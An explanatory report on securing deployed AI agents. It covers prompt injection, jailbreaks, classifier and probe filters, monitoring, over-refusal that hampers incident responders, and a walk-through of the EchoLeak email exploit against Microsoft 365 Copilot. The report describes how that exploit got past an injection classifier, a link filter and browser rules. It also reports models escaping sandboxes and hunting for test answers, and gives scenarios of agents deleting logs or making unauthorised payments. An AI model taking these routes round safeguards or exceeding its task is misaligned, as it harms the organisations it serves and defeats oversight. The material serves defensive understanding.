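# Security controls for deployed AI systems and agents: blocking attacks, detecting them and limiting what the system can do

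## What is protected and the three kinds of control

Security controls for deployed AI systems guard against outsiders who take over a working system, users who put it to harmful use, and actions by the system itself that nobody asked for. The first such controls dealt mostly with chatbots, which can do harm only through what they write. The potential for harm grew when companies connected the same models to email, files, payment systems and command lines. An *agent* is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through such tools over several steps. A manipulated agent may delete a database rather than just explain how to do it.

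The AI search company Perplexity's submission to the US standards agency, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), sorts what is at stake under the three traditional headings of computer security. Confidentiality means private data stay private. Integrity means nobody changes records, files or decisions without authority, and availability means the service keeps running. Even without an attacker, an agent can damage all three through a wrong setting or a misread request.

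### The parts of a deployed system

The central component is the model, usually a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained to continue text and produces only text. The *harness* is the software around the model that connects it to its instructions, its tools and the place where its commands run. The *context* is everything the model receives as input at a given step: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents, and the results of earlier actions. Tools are the services the model can call, such as a calendar or a web browser. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to those services. The execution environment is the laptop, server or container where the commands run, together with the files and networks it can reach.

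Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude, the company's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and amount, assigns a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and then try again. Without tools, Claude could read the receipts but could not submit the claim.

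*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's cycle as six steps in a fixed order. The agent receives its prompts, retrieves background documents if it has a store of them, reasons about what to do, and writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. The environment then executes the call, and the result goes back into the context for the next round.

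The model only writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out in the expense system. A company can put a check between the request and its execution that does not depend on the model's judgement, and much of agent security depends on what that check is. The harness does not provide this protection automatically. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that isolation comes from the execution environment and the controls around it.

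### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account by the company's engineers, divides the risks by where the trouble starts.

An outside attacker may attack the surrounding software by conventional means or the model with text. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the system.

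A user may also cause the problem, through malice or carelessness. A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid. Agents can also be misused in cruder ways. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and so deletes the evidence.

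A model can also exceed its task without an attacker being involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network a program can reach) to finish a job, and have searched a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Better models misread situations less often, but they are also more able to find routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. A filter that looks for hostile text won't catch these cases, because the instructions were harmless.

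### Why models cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software also had an injection problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers have largely solved this problem, but David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, why the same solution does not work for language models. Databases handle commands and stored values separately, so a programmer can pass user input through a channel that the database will never read as a command. A language model has no such channel because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line telling the model to approve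 the candidate, the model bases its output on both the recruiter's request and the hidden line.

Most models receive their input in segments labelled as system instructions, user messages and so on, and are trained to give some segments priority over others. Li and colleagues write that the harness joins these segments into a single sequence, with the labels as additional tokens, and that nothing in the model's architecture prevents a low-priority segment from steering the output. The priority is a learned tendency that competes with others, such as giving weight to the most recent text and complying with the latest request.

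Several methods can strengthen this habit. Microsoft (2025) describes one of its own defences, Spotlighting, which puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character throughout it or re-encodes it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Other researchers have given each source its own numerical signature inside the model. Newer models also follow the ranking of instructions more reliably than older ones did. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rightly classes delimiters, role labels and warnings as good engineering practice rather than a hard boundary. They make a successful injection less likely, and how much less has to be measured.

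A further difficulty is that people often want an agent to follow instructions in what it reads, such as the set-up steps in a project's documentation, or to choose between actions based on a file's contents. Wang and colleagues found that many defences did well on existing tests because they suppressed outside content and few of the test tasks needed it. When they tried eight defences on tasks that did need it, none combined security, usefulness and speed. Even a model that could perfectly identify the source of each sentence would have to judge which outside instructions its user wanted it to follow.

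*Confused deputy* is an old term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C regards language models as inherently confusable deputies. David C therefore advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the consequences.

### How agents widen the attack surface

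A system's attack surface is the set of inputs and channels through which an adversary can reach the system. Each part of an agent adds to this surface.

Tools add risk in two ways. The tool itself may be malicious, and even a sound tool's output can carry a prompt injection into the model's context. Anthropic notes that a remotely hosted tool can also change after a customer has approved it, so the earlier review may not cover the version now in use.

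Memory lets an attack persist across conversations. An agent that keeps notes reloads them later, including any falsehood or instruction an attacker has planted, whereas a chatbot with no memory starts each conversation afresh. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that an agent can keep acting on a corrupted premise long after the original source has disappeared.

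Li and colleagues observe that desktop security gives human users enough access to do serious damage and relies on most of them being honest, afraid of being caught, and slow. An autonomous agent lacks the last two restraints, since it works at machine speed and is not deterred by fear of punishment.

Using several agents adds risk when they trust one another's output. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. In the audit log, the attacker's actions look like normal activity by a trusted agent. Splitting work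 among several agents can help if one of them reads the risky material and passes on only structured facts. It increases the risk when the main agent trusts a helper's report more than it would have trusted the original web page.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI uses an invoice to show how an agent differs from the workers and programs that companies already know how to control. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, and checks with someone when a detail looks odd. Fixed software applies its rules and stops at anything outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use, and can continue when information is missing.

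Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. The employee recognises that renewing is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The software stops because renewing falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing serves its task and try to pay. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes every technical check, even though nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

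Two measures help to assess a case like this. The *reachable surface* is all the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. The *blast radius* is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. If the payment system refuses any payment without a matching purchase order, the agent can still reach it, but the renewal fails and the remaining danger is a wrong payment against a genuine order. OpenAI adds a third measure, the most serious result an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a separate decision.

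Limiting an agent's actions may not protect the data it has read. For example, an agent that summarises customer complaints and drafts replies may need a person's approval to send anything. This limits what the agent can send, but sensitive records it has already read may still leak through another permitted route, and a disclosure is hard to undo.

### Preventive controls, defensive controls and runtime constraints

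A *preventive control* is meant to stop an attack or a dangerous request from succeeding. Examples include training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs or outputs. Many filters are *classifiers*, models that label an input, output or action as allowed or suspect. Two numbers describe how well a preventive control works. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, in a stated test, that achieve the attacker's aim. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate requests or actions that the control wrongly blocks or flags.

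A *defensive control* detects an attack or an unauthorised action and responds to it, through monitoring, alerts, investigation and shutdown. False alarms are a persistent problem. If an agent reads 10,000 items a day, one of which carries an injection, a classifier that catches every injection but wrongly flags 1% of harmless items will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Li and colleagues point out that agents make this worse because they take in harmless material continuously, and that discarding everything flagged would severely impair them. Responders need to be able to both stop a task and cancel its access token, because stopping the task may leave another service with a valid token, and cancelling the token does not stop work already under way.

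A *runtime constraint* is a limit on what the running system can reach or do, enforced regardless of the model's output. *Least privilege* means giving a program or person only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. *Egress control* restricts where a system can send data. *Information-flow control* tracks where data came from and uses that to decide where it may go and what it may influence. These limits work the same way against all three sources of harm. If a password never enters the sandbox, no attacker, user or model exceeding its task can send it out from there. The limits make the system less useful because they also block legitimate work that needs what they forbid, and whatever they permit can still be abused.

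| Control | What it does | Main kind | Where it overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model less likely to obey an attacker or a forbidden request | Preventive | Can also teach the model to pause and ask |
| Input filter | Blocks suspect text before the model acts on it | Preventive | Defensive when it alerts a security team |
| Output filter | Withholds a forbidden answer or a suspect action | Preventive | Defensive when its flags lead to an investigation |
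| Permissions | Fix which data and functions the agent may use | Runtime constraint | Withdrawing them is a defensive response |
| Sandbox | Confines files, processes and network access | Runtime constraint | Attempts to break out can trigger alerts |
| Egress control | Limits where data can go | Runtime constraint | Blocked transfers are evidence for investigators |
| Approval gate | Holds an action until a person or another system decides | Runtime constraint | The decision is only as good as the reviewer's attention |
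| Monitoring | Looks for signs of attack or unauthorised action | Defensive | Preventive if it can halt an action before it completes |
| Logging | Records who asked for what and what happened | Defensive | Supplies examples for better filters |
| Shutdown | Stops the task or the whole system | Defensive | An automatic time or spending limit is a runtime constraint |

These categories overlap, and published guidance divides controls differently. Microsoft comes closest to this division, with prevention, detection and impact mitigation, but it puts its input classifier, Prompt Shields, under detection and the user's consent under impact mitigation. The international standard ISO/IEC 27002, as the compliance assessor Schellman summarises it, classifies controls as preventive if they act before a threat occurs, detective if they act during it and corrective if they act after it. Under that scheme,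 a sandbox set up in advance could count as preventive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, organises its general cybersecurity framework under six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), and filters and sandboxes would both fit under Protect.

These controls can also be divided into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic control lowers the chance of an attack and will sometimes miss one. A deterministic control rules out a particular outcome by design, provided the software enforcing it has no flaw. Any control that relies on a model to recognise an attack is probabilistic. Most runtime constraints are deterministic, though an approval gate stops being so if the reviewer approves a request without reading it.

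### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, says the most dangerous designs combine three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, then follow them to collect private data and send it to the attacker.

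An email assistant has all three capabilities because anyone can write to it, its inbox holds private messages, and it can send mail. The Frontier Model Forum uses this example to show how removing or narrowing any one capability helps. The assistant might read mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients, though each restriction also makes it less useful. The third capability, sending information out, is easy to overlook because loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can also carry information out. According to Willison, when researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors usually blocked the route by which data could leave, and the models remained vulnerable to injection. Users who combine tools from several suppliers may create the trifecta even if no single supplier provided all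 three capabilities.

The rule concerns theft. It says little about damage: the patching agent that wiped the firewall logs needed no outgoing channel.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries and layered controls

Willison harshly criticizes products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security. The chance of success over repeated attempts supports his view. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 1% of the time, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Against a filter that misses 5% of attacks, it passes 50% at the 14th.

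Real attempts are not independent. Success is more likely than the formula predicts if the attacker learns from each failure, and less likely if the target is immune to the method. Anthropic reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, somewhat below the 9.5% expected from 100 independent attempts.

Detection also changes this calculation. If each failed try at the same 1% attack has a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%, even if the attacker never gives up. This modest level of detection might help more than a much better filter. Shutting an attacker out for good is hard, though, because they can start again with a new account or move on to one of many other targets.

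The other standard answer is *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that safety survives the failure of some. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes them all is the product of their miss rates. Three such layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one attack in a thousand.

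Now suppose all three layers share a blind spot that covers 5% of attacks. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it misses about 5.3% of those outside the blind spot. Even if those misses are independent, the three layers together miss every attack in the blind spot and about 0.015% of the rest. That is about 5% of all attacks, fifty times the first answer, and a fourth layer with the same blind spot would leave it at about 5%.

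Blind spots like this are common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. The paper also cites a recent study of code from twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

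Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured how often controls on agents miss the same bad actions. The study ran 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a sound system should block, past AI judges and a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors were independent, they would have missed only 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors. Adding this weaker but different kind of control to a judge therefore worked better than adding a second judge. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' overlap came from a shared way of reading and how much from cases that are hard for anyone.

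Nobody in that experiment was trying to evade the controls, which limits how far the 1.3% can be trusted. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of actions from technical areas they did not target. The multiplication applies only to layers that have to recognise something as bad. A payment system that refuses all new contracts does not have to tell good ones from bad ones. Attacks in the blind spot still reach the invoice agent, and the agent may still try to sign a contract, but the payment system refuses that particular contract.

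## Filters against dangerous requests: the classifiers around Claude

When a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the answer itself is harmful, so a limit like the payment system's refusal of new contracts doesn't help. A person or a system has to recognise the question or the answer as forbidden. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such questions, but jailbreaks often defeat that training, so it also runs separate classifiers around the model.

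In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the first version of the classifiers to guard against a person without scientific training who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person needs detailed answers to many questions and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use. The researchers therefore concentrated on *universal jailbreaks*, which reliably defeat the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a subject.

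### Written rules and synthetic examples

The method starts from a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language that define permitted and forbidden content. The chemical-weapons version permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the rules for permitted content, the classifiers would block far too many harmless questions.

A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse then writes some questions and answers that the rules allow and others that they forbid. The researchers make more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless material from contractors. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

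With this data they fine-tune two language models. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. At every token of Claude's answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Because this check runs while Claude is writing, users can read the answer as it appears.

### The 2025 tests

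Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype against human attackers. They invited 405 participants to make it answer ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best participant got six answers. The researchers traced one apparent full success to a fault in the software around the output classifier. The fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

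The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Anthropic reports that in automated tests of an improved version, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic also challenged the public to break the system. One participant found a universal jailbreak, and the company paid $55,000 in prizes.

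By Willison's standard for web security, a filter that lets 4.4% of attacks through has failed. That rate matters less in the weapons case, because the attacker needs many successes. Suppose someone needs ten answers and each attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of success. They will need about 227 attempts on average, and about 217 of those will fail, many by setting off a classifier. If each failure carries a 10% chance of a permanent ban, the chance of collecting all ten answers is about one in 100,000. This calculation no longer holds if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because one method then works on all ten questions. It also fails if a banned attacker can open new accounts, since they keep the answers already collected.

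### The 2026 successor

Further testing found a weakness in this design. Neither classifier processed the question and the answer together, so a harmful answer could pass as harmless when checked without the question. The methods that exploited this weakness also made the model less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one method and to 49% under another. The large difference between those two lower scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

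In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer in the light of the question. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put a lighter check in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can flag far more traffic without annoying users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar checks for Google's models, traces such cascades to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

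In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*. To produce each token, Claude computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. One odd word can briefly raise the score, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens, which makes the probe respond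 to sustained evidence.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. This pairing beat a pair of ordinary classifiers in tests, apparently because the probe's scores overlap less with a classifier's than a second classifier's would. Yang's experiment showed the same advantage from combining fixed text-matching rules with an AI judge.

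Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A serious breach here means a jailbreak that got harmful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, two separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
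| Two-stage cascade without probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly reduces the cost of filtering, to roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports that refusals affecting harmless users fell by 87%, from the original rate of 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that improvement did not come from the new architecture, because the first-generation design had already reached 0.073% in the same comparison.

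The evidence on robustness is even weaker. The final system's figure is based on one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. If its breach rate were the same as the first generation's, testers would have expected 3.7 serious breaches, and would have seen one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. But bounty hunters had also failed to find a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade answer in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model, and outside experts then found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

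Anthropic has since automated part of this testing. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. It judged this by comparing the method with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

### Account monitoring and bans

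The classifiers score one exchange at a time, while account monitoring detects patterns across many, such as a user repeatedly rewording a blocked question, and can lead to a ban. Monitoring requires keeping records, which reduces customers' privacy somewhat. According to the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of business customers' traffic for its most capable class of models, for safety purposes.

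Monitoring can catch people who get past the filters, though often after they have done some harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The company spent about ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic describes such cases in public threat reports, which let other providers and likely victims look for the same behaviour. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, links to the September 2026 report when warning of cyberattacks and bioterrorism in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The reports cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught, so readers can't tell from them what share it misses.

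### One model, two levels of access

A provider can also limit who has access to a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

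Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and most biology research tasks, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). When they block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). If they block a request by mistake, the user therefore gets a response from a weaker model, which may also refuse.

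Anthropic released the first Fable in June 2026. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it had considered models of this class too dangerous for any existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the company had set the model's safeguards conservatively to release it quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

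A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls on the model. Fable returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

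In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that more than half of the earlier version's blocks were unnecessary.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The company separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

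The pause is consistent with the claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are sound. A filter with the same miss rate lets through more dangerous help when the model behind it is more capable, so the filter has to improve to keep the risk at the same level. Anthropic chose to give up some launches while it improves its filters. A less patient company could release the more capable model with the old filter, and its users might notice no difference.

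### Monitors of the model's internal activity

The probe in the weapons filter checks Claude's activations for signs of one kind of harm. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is building broader monitors to catch unwanted behaviour by the model itself, including behaviour that does not appear in its written reasoning. Some of the team's tools translate internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production.

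Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now considers this work more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this trend continues, a monitor that reads only text will miss more.

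But the team judged on 3 December that the internal monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The weapons probe has an easier task. Its designers could train it on many examples labelled from written rules, and a second classifier checks what it flags. Nobody can write comparable rules for every way a model might misbehave. For now the internal monitors make more sense as an extra source of alerts, alongside controls that still work when the monitors miss something.

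### When refusals hinder defenders

In July 2026, incident responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were dealing with an intrusion. Commercial models refused their security requests, so they switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's filters.

The filters can block incident responders, who need to examine hostile code and work out what an attacker did, because their requests can closely resemble the attacker's own. An attacker can prepare in advance, try several accounts or start with an open-weight model. Responders are short of time, and they discover in the middle of an emergency that they can't rely on their usual tool.

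Refusals also keep capable tools from people who would use them well. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software flaws in Anthropic's test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in their scans. Fable sends blocked security requests to Opus 4.8, an older model.

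The safeguards also hinder some people who do no security work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. The post also reports that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. Handing a task to an older model to avoid one risk may therefore add another.

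There is still a good case for accepting wrongful refusals, because helping an attacker may cause irreversible damage, while a refused responder loses time and may find another tool. Unfiltered models weaken this argument only to the extent that they can do the same work. If the filtered model is substantially better, denying attackers its help still has value. And if a provider removed the filter for everyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers could avoid it by making the same claim.

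Vetting is one solution, provided that it happens early, because a hospital or software company can't usefully apply while an intruder is in its network. Providers could approve incident-response teams in advance, just as companies sign contracts with security firms before they need them. Providers can also offer a powerful model through a product with a limited purpose. For example, Anthropic lets enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 to scan code through Claude Security, even if they are outside the Cyber Verification Program. This helps them find flaws, but a responder analysing a live intrusion needs to do more than a code scanner allows.

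For biological weapons, refusal is better on balance because few people need the forbidden details and a single failure could be catastrophic. Broad refusals are much harder to justify in cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same help as attackers, unless the people who respond to attacks actually get vetted access.

### Why a list of forbidden subjects is the easier case

This kind of filter suits weapons for three reasons that don't apply to most other harms. The text of an exchange usually contains enough information to classify it, regardless of who is asking. Legitimate requests for the forbidden details are rare, so a strict rule inconveniences few people. And the amateur Sharma and colleagues had in mind needs a long series of good answers, so a filter can be effective even if it sometimes fails.

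Cybersecurity only partly meets these conditions. Whether a penetration test is a crime depends on whether the system's owner agreed to it, which the conversation may not show. A classifier that recognises an exploit still cannot establish that the owner gave permission. The verification programmes supply some of the missing information by checking organisations before they make requests.

The figures from Claude are consistent with this, though they are only roughly comparable. The weapons filter refused 0.05% of queries. At that rate, about 1% of 20-query sessions would have at least one refusal if refusals fell at random. Fable 5's wider safeguards, which also covered cybersecurity, triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch.

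An agent's everyday actions meet hardly any of the conditions. The same command to delete a log file may be routine housekeeping or the insider's attempt to destroy evidence through the patching agent described earlier. Forwarding a contract to an outside address may be the assigned task or a theft. A constitution can forbid help with nerve agents in one sentence, but a useful rule about deleting files or sending email would have to refer to who gave the instruction, what the file contains and who is entitled to receive it.

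An attacker also doesn't need a long run of successes against an agent, as they would to get help with a weapon. One payment or one email may be enough, so a 4.4% success rate that is tolerable for weapons may be too high for agents. A classifier can still reduce the number of attacks that get through, but software that tracks permissions and the origin of data is better suited to deciding whether a particular email may leave the company.

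## An assistant that reads company mail: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, reported that an outsider could make Copilot leak a company's data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711.

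### How an outsider's email reaches the model

Copilot's language model has no knowledge of a particular company's projects, so the software around it first looks up relevant material and adds it to the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, reports that Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. A question about a project might bring up a colleague's plan, a chat and a supplier's email, and the model receives all three as one text.

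Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can add to what it reads by sending a message. The researchers who found the attack called it "zero-click", although it worked only if the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. This requirement gave little protection, because the researchers could make one email match questions on many everyday topics.

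Once the email was in the context, its instructions could direct the model to the most sensitive material there, which could be the conversation so far, any message or file Copilot had fetched, or the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. Copilot was a confused deputy because it used the employee's access to follow an outsider's instructions.

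### The controls the email passed

Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack and had put several controls in its way. In order, they were:

1. **An injection classifier**, meant to block text carrying instructions for the AI before the model received it. It missed this email, which read like an ordinary business request to a human recipient.
2. **A link filter**, meant to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, because a web address can carry stolen data. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed some equivalents. Images got through the same gap, and a browser loads images without waiting for a click.
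3. **Browser rules**, known as a content security policy, which list the sites from which a page may load images and other content. They blocked the attacker's server. But they allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would contact other addresses on request, and this service passed the data on.

Copilot also normally cites the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee, but the email suppressed its own citation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, notes that the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

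Only the classifier depended on a model's judgement. The link filter and the browser rules were deterministic controls, which guarantee only what their designers wrote down. Both failed for reasons familiar from older software. The filter's definition of a link was incomplete, and the browser rules trusted a whole domain without accounting for everything the services on it could do.

### Five months to a fix

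Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Gruss considered five months a very long time to fix such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the time needed to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

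Customers did not have to install anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting they could have used to prevent the attack.

There is no known victim. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, and its advisory reported no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists no exploitation in its assessment, which is part of the official record reproduced in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). Outsiders can't easily check this because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Stolen data would also have gone from the browser to a Microsoft address, so a customer's network records might have looked normal.

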